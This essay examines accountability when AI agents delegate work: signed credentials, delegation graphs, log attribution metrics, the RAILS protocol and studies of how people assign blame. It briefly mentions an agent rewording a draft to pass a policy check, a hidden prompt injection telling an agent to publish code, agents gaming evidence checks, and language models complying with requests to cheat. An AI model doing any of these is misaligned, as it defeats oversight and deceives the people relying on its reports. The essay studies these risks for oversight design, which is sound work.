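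The record also needs to include failed attempts. In one example, an agent looks up customer records and drafts an email, but a policy check blocks the draft. The agent changes the text, gets a person's approval on the second try, and sends the email. A log of only the lookup and the sent email would show nothing suspicious, so an investigator would not know to ask whether the change was a proper correction or a way around the check.

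### A signed permission to act

The entry for authority and limits is worth little if anyone could have added it afterwards. A digital signature solves part of this problem. The signer creates it with a private key that nobody else holds, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the signature is genuine and that the text has not changed since.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a credential of this type for AI agents. It contains the identities of the agent and its human owner, one permission, a start time and an end time. The agent may act only if four conditions hold: the person named in the credential is registered as its owner, that person has granted the permission, the current time is between the start and end times, and nobody has revoked the grant.

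Revocation is the hardest of the four to get right, because it may arrive while an action is under way. In the paper's worked example, Alice lets a trading agent make trades of up to $50,000 for 30 days. On day 15 the agent becomes suspiciously slow, and Alice revokes its permission while a $50,000 trade is waiting. Any trade above $10,000 has to wait 64 blocks, or about 13 minutes, on the blockchain that records the permissions. A revocation takes about 20 blocks to become final, so Alice can be sure of stopping the trade only if she revokes within the first 44 blocks, or roughly nine minutes. An expiry date limits the damage if nobody notices a problem in time.

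This credential covers one delegation, from a person to an agent. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) covers agents that delegate further. An agent can pass on narrower authority than it received, add conditions such as a location, or require several people to approve. A depth limit, K, caps the number of further handovers, so K = 0 forbids any. Ibrahim and Li prove that, in their model, an agent can gain access to a resource only if a human has that access, an unbroken chain of valid delegations leads from that human to the agent, and the agent is working in a context that covers the resource.

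They do not put all this into a signed token, because a token's contents stay fixed once someone has issued it. Their software keeps the delegations in a live graph and consults it at every request, so if the human withdraws the first delegation, every agent that depended on it loses access at the next check. A signed credential has a different advantage, since people outside the system can verify it later. The bridge survey could use both:

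1. A manager at the drone firm signs a credential for the coordinating agent. It covers photographing and assessing the bridge from 08:00 to 12:00, with K = 1.
2. The coordinating agent signs a second credential for the image agent and attaches the first. The second covers only labelling photographs of the deck, expires at 11:00 and has K = 0.
3. The image agent asks for the photographs. The program that stores them verifies both signatures and follows the chain back to the manager, who is entitled to use the photographs.
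4. The program checks that the second credential stays within the first, that neither has expired, and that the live graph shows no revocation.
5. The image agent tries to give a glare-removal agent access to the photographs. The program refuses because K = 0.

The fourth step is harder than it looks because, although a program can easily compare two expiry times, someone has to specify that "photographs of the deck" are part of "the bridge". Ibrahim and Li leave such orderings to the designers of each application. They also describe the depth limit but do not include it in their core model.

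Such checks can limit the harm a tricked agent does. In the paper's example, a document contains a hidden instruction to publish a company's code. The agent that reads the document may be fooled, but it only has permission to read, so its attempt to publish fails. The checks only work on channels that a program monitors. If the image agent can send the photographs to the glare remover through any other channel, K = 0 will not stop it.

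### Measuring how much of a chain the log recovers

Nian and colleagues propose two measures of how well a log preserves responsibility. For each relevant action s, let ρ(s) be the true chain of responsibility, listed from the performer back to the principal. Let r(s) be the longest unbroken part of it that the log recovers, starting with the performer. If there are N relevant actions, then

attribution completeness = (number of actions for which r(s) is the whole of ρ(s)) / N,

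attribution chain depth = (sum of the lengths of r(s)) / N.

In this invented log of the survey, the image agent managed to use the glare remover after all:

| Action | True chain, performer first | What the log recovers | Length recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the flight | Route planner, coordinating agent, firm, commander | Everyone | 4 of 4 |
| Remove glare | Glare remover, image agent, coordinating agent, firm, commander | Glare remover | 1 of 5 |
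| Label the deck "intact" | Image agent, coordinating agent, firm, commander | Everyone | 4 of 4 |
| Approve the label | Analyst, firm, commander | Nobody, because of the shared login | 0 of 3 |
| Send the summary | Language-model agent, coordinating agent, firm, commander | Language-model agent, coordinating agent | 2 of 4 |

The log recovers the whole chain for two of the five actions, so attribution completeness is 40%. Attribution chain depth is (4 + 1 + 4 + 0 + 2)/5, or 2.2, while the true chains have an average length of 4. Separate logins for the analysts would raise completeness to 60% and depth to 2.8.

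Depth is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the true chains. A log that recovers half of an eight-party chain scores 4 for that action, which is more than a log can score for recovering all of a three-party chain. The measures also require the log to identify the individual who performed each action. If it showed only that somebody at the firm approved the label, the approval would score 0. That is appropriate for deciding whom to blame, but a court that only has to decide whether the firm should pay for an employee's carelessness may not need the analyst's name.

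Both measures require the true chain, which an investigator usually does not have after an accident. They are therefore most useful in rehearsals, where the firm knows exactly who did what and can check how much of that can be recovered from the log. Nian and colleagues do not report either measure for any real system.

### Making the choice of contractor count

A complete chain identifies who chose each contractor, but attaches no consequence to a bad choice. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) proposes a protocol that would add one. It borrows the idea of clearing from finance. Before a payment becomes final, a neutral body determines whether each party has done what it promised.

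Under RAILS, each time an agent delegates a task onward, it and the receiving agent both sign a new obligation. The obligation sets out the task, forbidden actions, the criteria for success and the evidence required. Whether the receiving agent met the obligation is decided separately for each link, and the result goes into a lasting record of that agent's reliability. The delegating agent's record also reflects whom it chose, on what terms, and how strong the evidence had to be. If the coordinating agent keeps hiring careless image agents, its record gets worse even when it does the rest of its work well. A poor record can lead to more checks and a larger deposit on later jobs.

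De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan's freight example shows why separate obligations help. A logistics agent with a spending limit hires a broker agent, which hires a carrier agent, which irrevocably books a port slot at a price above the limit. The carrier broke its obligation if that obligation included the limit, but if the broker left the limit out, the broker made the mistake. The result can still be bad when each obligation looks acceptable, and de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan leave how to divide fault along such a chain to future work.

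RAILS also grades evidence. An agent's unsigned report is the weakest, followed by a report it has signed. Above these are a signed statement from an independent witness and a receipt from an uninvolved system, neither of which outranks the other. Attestation by tamper-resistant hardware is stronger, and mathematical proof is strongest. The parties agree on a minimum grade, and a verdict counts only if all the evidence behind it meets that minimum. In the bridge example, the image agent's report of "intact" would be a self-report, while an army engineer's signed inspection would count as a witness statement.

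One of their examples separates permission from performance. A user asks a shopping agent for a 100-watt laptop charger costing no more than $60. The agent buys a 65-watt model for $45 from an approved shop, which delivers exactly what the agent ordered. Every permission was valid, but the user has the wrong charger. The error would not appear in a log of permissions, but comparing the delivered charger's specification with the original request reveals it.

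### How far the proposals have been tested

| Proposal | Evidence so far | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ramil and colleagues | Mathematical proofs and a worked example | No working system |
| Ibrahim and Li | Proofs, and speed tests on 13 simulated workplaces; the median check took less than 7 milliseconds | No test with real agents |
| Nian and colleagues | Separate tests of tools they had built themselves | No complete audit of one system |
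| de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan | 180 invented cases with nine language models, and about 1.23 million simulated events | No real transactions |

Checking every action can take little time, despite the common objection that it would be too slow. One tool that Nian and colleagues tested inspects each action before an agent carries it out and adds a signed entry to the log. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, blocked all 48 attacks in the test and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless actions. But it recorded who or what directly performed an action more reliably than the chain of delegation behind it, and investigators of delegated work need that chain most.

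In the main RAILS test, language models acted as judges and decided whether to accept an agent's report that it had finished a job. Some reports came in pairs with the same wording, one about sound work and the other about defective work. Because the wording was identical, no judge could accept the honest reports more often than the false ones, which shows how little a judge can learn from an agent's own account when the defect lies elsewhere. When an agent's report was the only evidence, the judges accepted between 0% and 96.7% of the defective work. The four that accepted none of it also rejected at least half of the legitimate work.

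RAILS accepted none of the defective work either, because it does not count self-reports without supporting evidence. This strictness can also block jobs. In a simulation with a high minimum grade for every job, none went through, compared with 40.7% when the minimum depended on how much was at stake. No simulated attack got a payment past the minimum grade, but the protocol rules that out by definition, so the result mainly confirms that the program follows its specification. The published tests do not measure whether grading the choice of contractor leads agents to choose better ones.

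### Whether the choice was reasonable

Even if every entry in the survey's log is complete and genuine, the army cannot tell from it whether it was reasonable to use that image agent over muddy water. That depends on what warnings the firm had received, what alternatives it had and how much time there was. The log shows that the manager authorised the coordinating agent, which gave the photographs to the image agent at 09:10, and that a named analyst approved the label at 10:42, but not whether the analyst looked at the photographs.

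A firm can record some of this by keeping the warnings it received, listing the contractors it rejected and writing down its reasons before the result is known. Those reasons are more credible than ones written after a collapse. However, reasons written by an agent are a self-report, and people who have to fill in a box for every decision may soon paste in the same sentence each time. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan concede a similar danger in their own system, where agents may learn to produce evidence that satisfies the checks while the real work gets worse.

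Strict standards of evidence can also exclude true information. In some of the RAILS test cases, only an informal, unsigned note revealed the defect. RAILS declined to approve those jobs, but could not use the note to find the agent at fault. This is sensible for handling payments but poor for investigating an accident. If a junior analyst had messaged a colleague "supports look odd?", the army should want to read it. Whatever the logs contain, someone then has to weigh all the evidence against what a competent firm would have done.

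### When the party at fault holds the log

The drone firm keeps the log and may have the most to lose from its contents. It could alter entries, refuse to hand them over or never make them.

Alteration is the easiest of these problems to deal with. A program can compute a short code, called a hash, from each entry and include it in the next one, so that if someone changes an entry, the code stored in the next one no longer matches. But a firm that holds the only copy could recompute all the codes. Signing the log after the accident would not help because, as Nian and colleagues point out, the signature cannot show that nobody changed the log before then. It would be better for the firm to send the latest code to an independent custodian every few minutes during the survey. The custodian could not read the log from the code, but could later prove that someone had rewritten it.

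Preventing a firm from withholding its log from a court requires a stronger safeguard, such as having a custodian hold a full copy. But a full copy may contain personal data, trade secrets or military positions, and a single store of such records would attract thieves. Encryption would reduce the risk, especially if opening the log required keys from both the custodian and a court. In a chain of several companies, each may hold only a fragment of the record, and Nian and colleagues list combining fragments into one verdict as an unsolved problem.

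Neither arrangement helps when the firm never made the entry. The EU has a presumption against companies that withhold evidence. The law could extend it to firms that fail to keep a record their role required, unless they can show that the record is missing for an innocent reason. A careful firm would then have an interest in keeping good records.

Custody of the records lets a court or an investigator see the evidence, but not the public. The problem is greatest when a government investigates itself, as with the Pentagon's unpublished report on the Minab school. A law requiring publication of the findings by a fixed date would stop officials from choosing a convenient moment. Officials would object that publication may expose intelligence sources or make witnesses less frank. Those are good reasons to remove some passages and sometimes to delay publication, but an independent judge could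 decide what to remove and how long to wait.

Publication alone would impose no consequences. Ramil and colleagues acknowledge that their system can prove who is liable but cannot make that person pay, except from money locked up in advance. The army could require the drone firm to put down such a deposit before the flight and let an outside arbitrator decide whether the firm gets it back.

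## Where people place blame and how delegation changes behaviour

An arbitrator who decides whether the drone firm gets its deposit back has to study the evidence and apply the contract. Most people who read about the collapsed bridge will blame somebody without doing either. Whom they blame can end an analyst's career or spare a supplier, and it can determine who pays damages if they sit on a jury.

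The blame someone deserves, the blame others give them and the responsibility they feel often differ. An analyst who has two seconds for each photograph deserves little blame for missing a damaged bridge. Newspapers may blame the analyst anyway, because the analyst's name is on the report. The analyst may feel dreadful, while the manager who set the pace feels no responsibility. Arguments about responsibility gaps concern deserved blame, which no survey can measure. Experiments can show whom observers blame, how responsible the people in a chain feel, and how delegating changes what they do.

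### Machines in a chain of command

In *AI in the Sky* (2019), Bertram Malle, Stuti Thapa Magar and Matthias Scheutz asked people about a missile strike on a terrorist compound that would endanger a child but might prevent a terrorist attack. Superiors had approved the strike, but the final decision lay with a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI agent, depending on the version. Some people were unwilling to judge a machine morally, with 72% willing to judge the AI agent and 51% the drone.

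Those who were willing applied the same standard to all three, and more than 80% thought that the strike should go ahead. But they blamed the human pilot more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, and this difference was smaller for the machines. Malle and colleagues suggest that people saw the pilot as part of a chain of command whose approval helped justify a launch, and were less ready to see a machine that way.

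Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested a case in which nobody had approved the harm. They adapted Sparrow's example of an aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers. In their version, a general had sent the aircraft to attack a metal factory. Each of the 307 participants read about either an experienced human pilot or an AI pilot, and rated the moral responsibility of the pilot and the general from 1 to 7. The table gives the differences between the human and AI cases in standard deviations, where a difference of 0.8 counts as large.

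| Country | Participants | AI pilot, compared with human pilot | General who sent the AI, compared with general who sent the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 | 0.62 lower | 0.58 higher |
| Japan | 87 | 0.80 lower | 0.70 higher |
| Germany | 117 | 1.22 lower | 0.73 higher |

Replacing the pilot with an AI therefore moved responsibility up the chain. The average rating for the pilot and the general together was about the same in both versions, so participants did not treat the AI's bombing as an accident for which nobody was responsible. But they assigned some of the responsibility to the AI, whose average rating was above the middle of the scale, although most philosophers think a program cannot deserve blame.

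In Kneer and Christen's study, participants held the general more responsible after sending an AI than after sending a human pilot, although Kneer and Christen write that people partly excuse humans higher up the chain who work with an autonomous system. The general who sent the AI was still held less responsible than the human pilot was in the other version. If an army automated its pilots, its generals would be exposed to more blame, but no human would be blamed as much as the pilot would have been.

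These results come from one story and three rich, well-educated countries. People who gave the AI a high rating may also have meant only that it made the decision, though Kneer and Christen tried to prevent this by asking about causal responsibility separately.

Observers can also spread blame over more parties. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020), participants judged several parties connected with an AI or robot that had done something wrong, and held them all responsible and deserving of punishment to a similar degree. The supervisor got more blame if the system was supervised, and the others got more if it was fully autonomous, though some of the differences in responsibility were marginal. The pattern is still a reason to choose job titles carefully, because calling the two-second analyst a supervisor might attract blame without giving the analyst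 more control.

### When a person and a car both make a mistake

In the general's case, only the pilot did anything clearly wrong. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) studied cars with a main driver and a back-up driver who could intervene. Either driver could be a person or a machine. In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the back-up swerved into a pedestrian. In others, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the back-up failed to intervene, so both were at fault.

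When only the back-up erred, it made no difference whether the back-up was a person or a machine. In the first study, with 786 participants, the driver who erred scored about 82 out of 100 for blame and causal responsibility, and the other driver about 20.

In the second study, which had 382 participants, people on average blamed the machine less than the human when both made mistakes. The machine's blame score combines ratings of the car and its maker, and the two scores for people are calculated from the paper's regression.

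| Type of car | Main driver | Back-up driver |
|---|---|---|
| Person drives, machine can override | Person: 72.8 | Machine: 48.5 |
| Machine drives, person can take over | Machine: 59.5 | Person: 70.2 |
| Fully autonomous | Machine: 75.6 | None |

The first study included cars with two machine drivers, which help to explain the gap. A machine that drove towards the pedestrian scored 68.0 if its back-up was another machine and 57.2 if its back-up was a person, although it did the same thing in both cases. Participants rated people and machines as equally competent, so they were not excusing the machine for being a poor driver.

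In a third study, with 586 participants, the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five, and the gap between humans and machines disappeared, so the effect does not extend to every accident with two errors. Kneer and Christen also describe the wider evidence as mixed. Some experiments found that people judge artificial agents less harshly than humans, while others found that people blame the machine about as much or more.

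In the version they published two years later, *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues warn that juries may be too lenient with the makers of such cars, and suggest that national safety rules may be needed. The warning is reasonable, but a score of 50 or 60 is far from an acquittal, and these participants read only a short story, whereas a juror hears days of expert evidence.

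### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, people can blame a human who had limited control over the failure, usually the operator closest to it. Elish calls this a moral crumple zone because the human absorbs blame and so protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

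One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so operators inferred it from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they switched off the emergency pumps that could have cooled the reactor. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging that started the trouble but had kept the plant running. The *Los Angeles Times* headline was "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

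The crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009, illustrates how rules can help create a crumple zone. Under the certification standards that Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. The standards do not assess whether a pilot who has spent hours watching the autopilot can take over well. If the handover goes wrong, the autopilot has still met its standard, so the pilot appears to be the only part that failed.

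Blame does not always go to the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. Because of a software fault, the display showed that the machine had not delivered a dose when it had. Lawsuits targeted the manufacturer, and a *New York Times* headline mentioned a "Computer Mistake". Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault. Patients' complaints of pain were also the technicians' only sign that anything was wrong. An operator is more likely to become a crumple zone when an accident is in the news before anyone understands it and the operator seems to have had a chance to prevent it.

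The idea is weak as a test because one can't call blame misplaced without already knowing how much the operator deserved. The operators at Three Mile Island did make mistakes, and Elish accepts that these made the accident worse. It is therefore more useful to ask how much blame also reached the managers, designers and regulators.

### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Police released video of the driver looking down before the impact. Elish recounts that news coverage soon turned to the driver, and that Tempe's police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault.

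The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the US but does not prosecute, published its final findings in November 2019. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path, because its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's own system was driving, and Elish notes that this braking would probably have stopped the car in time.

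| Party | What the safety board found | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | Was looking at a phone, and would probably have had time to react if attentive | Pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, after a charge of negligent homicide; three years' probation |
| Uber | Assessed risks badly, supervised its drivers poorly and did too little about their complacency | No criminal charge; a settlement with Herzberg's relatives |
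| State of Arizona | Did not oversee the testing of automated cars sufficiently | No criminal charge |

The board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. It listed failures by Uber and Arizona as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. In March 2019, a county prosecutor had already found no basis for charging Uber with a crime.

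The safety driver, whose only job was to watch the road, watched a phone instead and deserves blame for what happened. An operator who has to understand a confusing alarm within seconds, as at Three Mile Island, has a much better excuse.

But Uber designed the job so that one person had to stay alert through long, uneventful drives, and people become less watchful when a machine is nearly always right. Some months earlier, it had put two people in each car. It could have kept the second person, checked the recordings of its drivers more often or left the emergency braking on. Any of these might have saved Herzberg, even with an inattentive driver.

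The prosecutions fit a weaker version of Elish's idea, in which the law stops after punishing the nearest person rather than punishing the wrong one. This is probably partly because a prosecutor can show a jury a video of one driver looking down, whereas a poor safety culture consists of many people's decisions, and it is much harder to prove that any one decision was criminal. The driver received the criminal punishment, and Uber reached a civil settlement with the family.

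### Whether the experiments fit the pattern

Awad and colleagues' results best support the idea of a crumple zone when both a person and a machine have erred, as in Tempe. Participants blamed a machine less when it shared the error with a human rather than with another machine. If jurors and journalists react the same way, adding a human back-up could protect a manufacturer's reputation even when that person adds little safety.

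Other results count against it. When only the machine erred, participants did not transfer its blame to the human beside it. In the two-error cases, the human back-up scored slightly lower than the human main driver, so being last in line to prevent the crash did not attract extra blame. And in Kneer and Christen's story, a distant general got more responsibility when the pilot was a machine, which is the opposite of what would happen if blame always stayed with the person nearest the harm. (No human was near the bomb in that version, so it is not a direct test.)

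None of these experiments varied how much control the nearest human had, the factor at the centre of Elish's argument. A better test would describe the same car failing to detect a pedestrian, but give the back-up driver one second to react in some versions and ten in others. If people blamed the driver almost as much with one second as with ten, that would be good evidence of a crumple zone. Such a test might still underestimate the problem outside the laboratory, where a company can influence what people hear first. Participants in an experiment know from the start that the machine failed, whereas the public in Tempe saw a video of the driver before learning why the car had not braked.

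### How responsible people in a chain feel

The safety driver had no one to pass the decision on to, but people higher up a chain give orders that others carry out. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022) studied how this affects their sense of responsibility. Participants came in pairs, and one could earn a little extra money each time the other received a real, mildly painful electric shock, which someone else delivered by pressing a button. A "commander" freely decided whether to order each shock, while an "intermediary" passed on an order from the experimenter. The commander's orders went to a person in some rounds and to a simple robot in others.

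The first study had 40 participants and the second had 48. Afterwards they reported how responsible they felt for the outcome of their orders.

| Role | Who pressed the button | Felt responsibility, first study | Felt responsibility, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | Robot | 82% | 86% |
| Commander | Person | 81% | 76% |
| Intermediary | Person | 56% | 56% |

Passing on somebody else's order reduced people's sense of responsibility much more than changing who carried it out. Commanders did not feel less responsible when a robot acted for them than when a person did, and in the second study they felt more responsible, perhaps because a robot leaves no other person to share the responsibility. These results offer some reassurance to people who fear that drones will make commanders careless.

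The extra responsibility did not change their behaviour, however. In the second study, commanders ordered an average of 22.6 shocks of a possible 60 through the robot and 22.5 through the person. People who generally felt more responsible did order fewer shocks (a correlation of −0.39), but this does not show that the feeling held them back, because kinder people may both feel more responsible and order fewer shocks.

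In each study, ten of the intermediaries said they had deliberately held back some of the shocks the experimenter had told them to order. A person in the chain can therefore stop a harmful order instead of passing it on.

The experiments also measured less conscious reactions. In the first study's brain scans, some regions associated with empathy and social perception responded less in commanders and intermediaries who acted through a person than in an earlier study's participants, who pressed the button themselves. The comparison includes only 23 people from the first study, and Caspar and colleagues warn against inferring mental states directly from brain activity. In the second study, one electrical response to the victim's pain was stronger when a robot delivered the shock.

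An earlier experiment, *Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018), included the person who carries out the order. Volunteers took turns as commander, executor and victim. The experiment measured the sense of agency, the feeling of being the author of one's action, through judgements of time, because an action and its result seem closer together in time to someone who feels in control. Executors had a weaker sense of agency when they obeyed orders than when they chose freely, and commanders also had a weaker sense of agency when they coerced someone else. Neither person may therefore fully feel that they caused the shock, although it took both of them to cause it.

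The 2022 study found no difference in this measure between commanders and intermediaries, despite the large difference in reported responsibility. Feeling in control of a button is evidently different from feeling responsible for what happens. The same may be true of military officers, although seeing a hand twitch on a screen is much milder than seeing the aftermath of a missile strike.

### Shifting blame through a delegate

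People may also delegate because they expect somebody else to get the blame. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, gave participants a choice between a fair and an unfair division of money, which they could make themselves or leave to someone else. Other participants could then punish them. Delegating shifted responsibility onto the person who made the final choice, and the chance to shift it was a strong motive for delegating.

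Observers therefore act as though responsibility can be delegated, despite what managers and officers say. Some of this shift in blame is deserved, because the delegate was free to choose the fair division. It is less deserved if the delegator picked someone likely to be unfair. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which principals tended to choose the agents who would give the least to others, and donations fell.

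Kneer and Christen cite experiments by Feier and colleagues (2022) in which superiors escaped more punishment by delegating to a machine than by delegating to a person, even though nobody can make a machine suffer. This is hard to reconcile with the case of the general who was rated more responsible for sending an AI pilot. People may judge differently when they rate responsibility for a war crime than when they decide whether to punish someone in a laboratory. It is too early to tell a commander that delegating to an AI will reliably increase or reduce the blame they receive.

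### Cheating through a machine

Delegation can also make it easier to do wrong without saying so. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked people to report the results of ten die rolls. The higher the numbers reported, the more people earned, from one cent for a one to six cents for a six. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others gave the task to a machine using one of three kinds of instructions.

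| How participants reported or gave instructions | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for what to report after each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose examples from which the machine would learn | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The percentages were similar in a study of 597 people and in another of 801 people who could choose whether to delegate. In Falcone and Castelfranchi's terms, the written rule is a closed task and the dial is an open one. To cheat with a rule, a participant had to write something like "if the roll is a two, report a six", while someone who turned the dial towards profit could leave the method to the machine.

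The 15% figure needs careful interpretation because the dial had seven settings and only full accuracy counted as honest. A person who moved it one notch may not have meant to cheat. But the main results held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the reported numbers instead, and when they changed the labels on the dial. A more serious limitation is that at most 60 cents was at stake, and people might take more care when the consequences are serious.

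In a later study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. They asked for cheating about a quarter of the time, and no more often from machines than from people. In a similar task about declaring income for tax, participants intended machines to declare 82.9% of the income and people to declare 85.0%, a small difference.

The agents' behaviour differed much more than the instructions they received. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out only about 25–40% of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money, while the language models carried out about 60–95%. A general reminder that dishonesty is wrong had a limited effect on most of the models. An explicit ban on misreporting, added at the end of the user's message, worked best.

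Those models, among them GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are well out of date, so the rates do not describe current systems. The effect of the instructions is likely to last longer, because it comes from the people who gave them. In a human chain, any of several people may refuse a dishonest order, like the intermediaries who held back shocks. Replacing the people in the chain with compliant programs removes those chances to refuse, even if nobody's intentions get worse.

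The collective-risk study's title reports that delegating to machines made people less selfish in a game where a group has to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. A likely reason is that participants who set a program's strategy in advance cannot abandon it when they become tempted or annoyed. But the study also cites work by Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about three times as much when they dealt with a machine instead of a person.

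It therefore matters a great deal what a program lets its principal leave unsaid. Suppose a manager at the drone firm tells the coordinating agent to "get as many bridges as possible reported open by noon". This makes a false report more likely, but the manager has not asked for one and can later deny having wanted it. If the software required the manager to state what evidence is needed to report a bridge open, the manager would have to either ask for a careless survey in writing or not ask for one.
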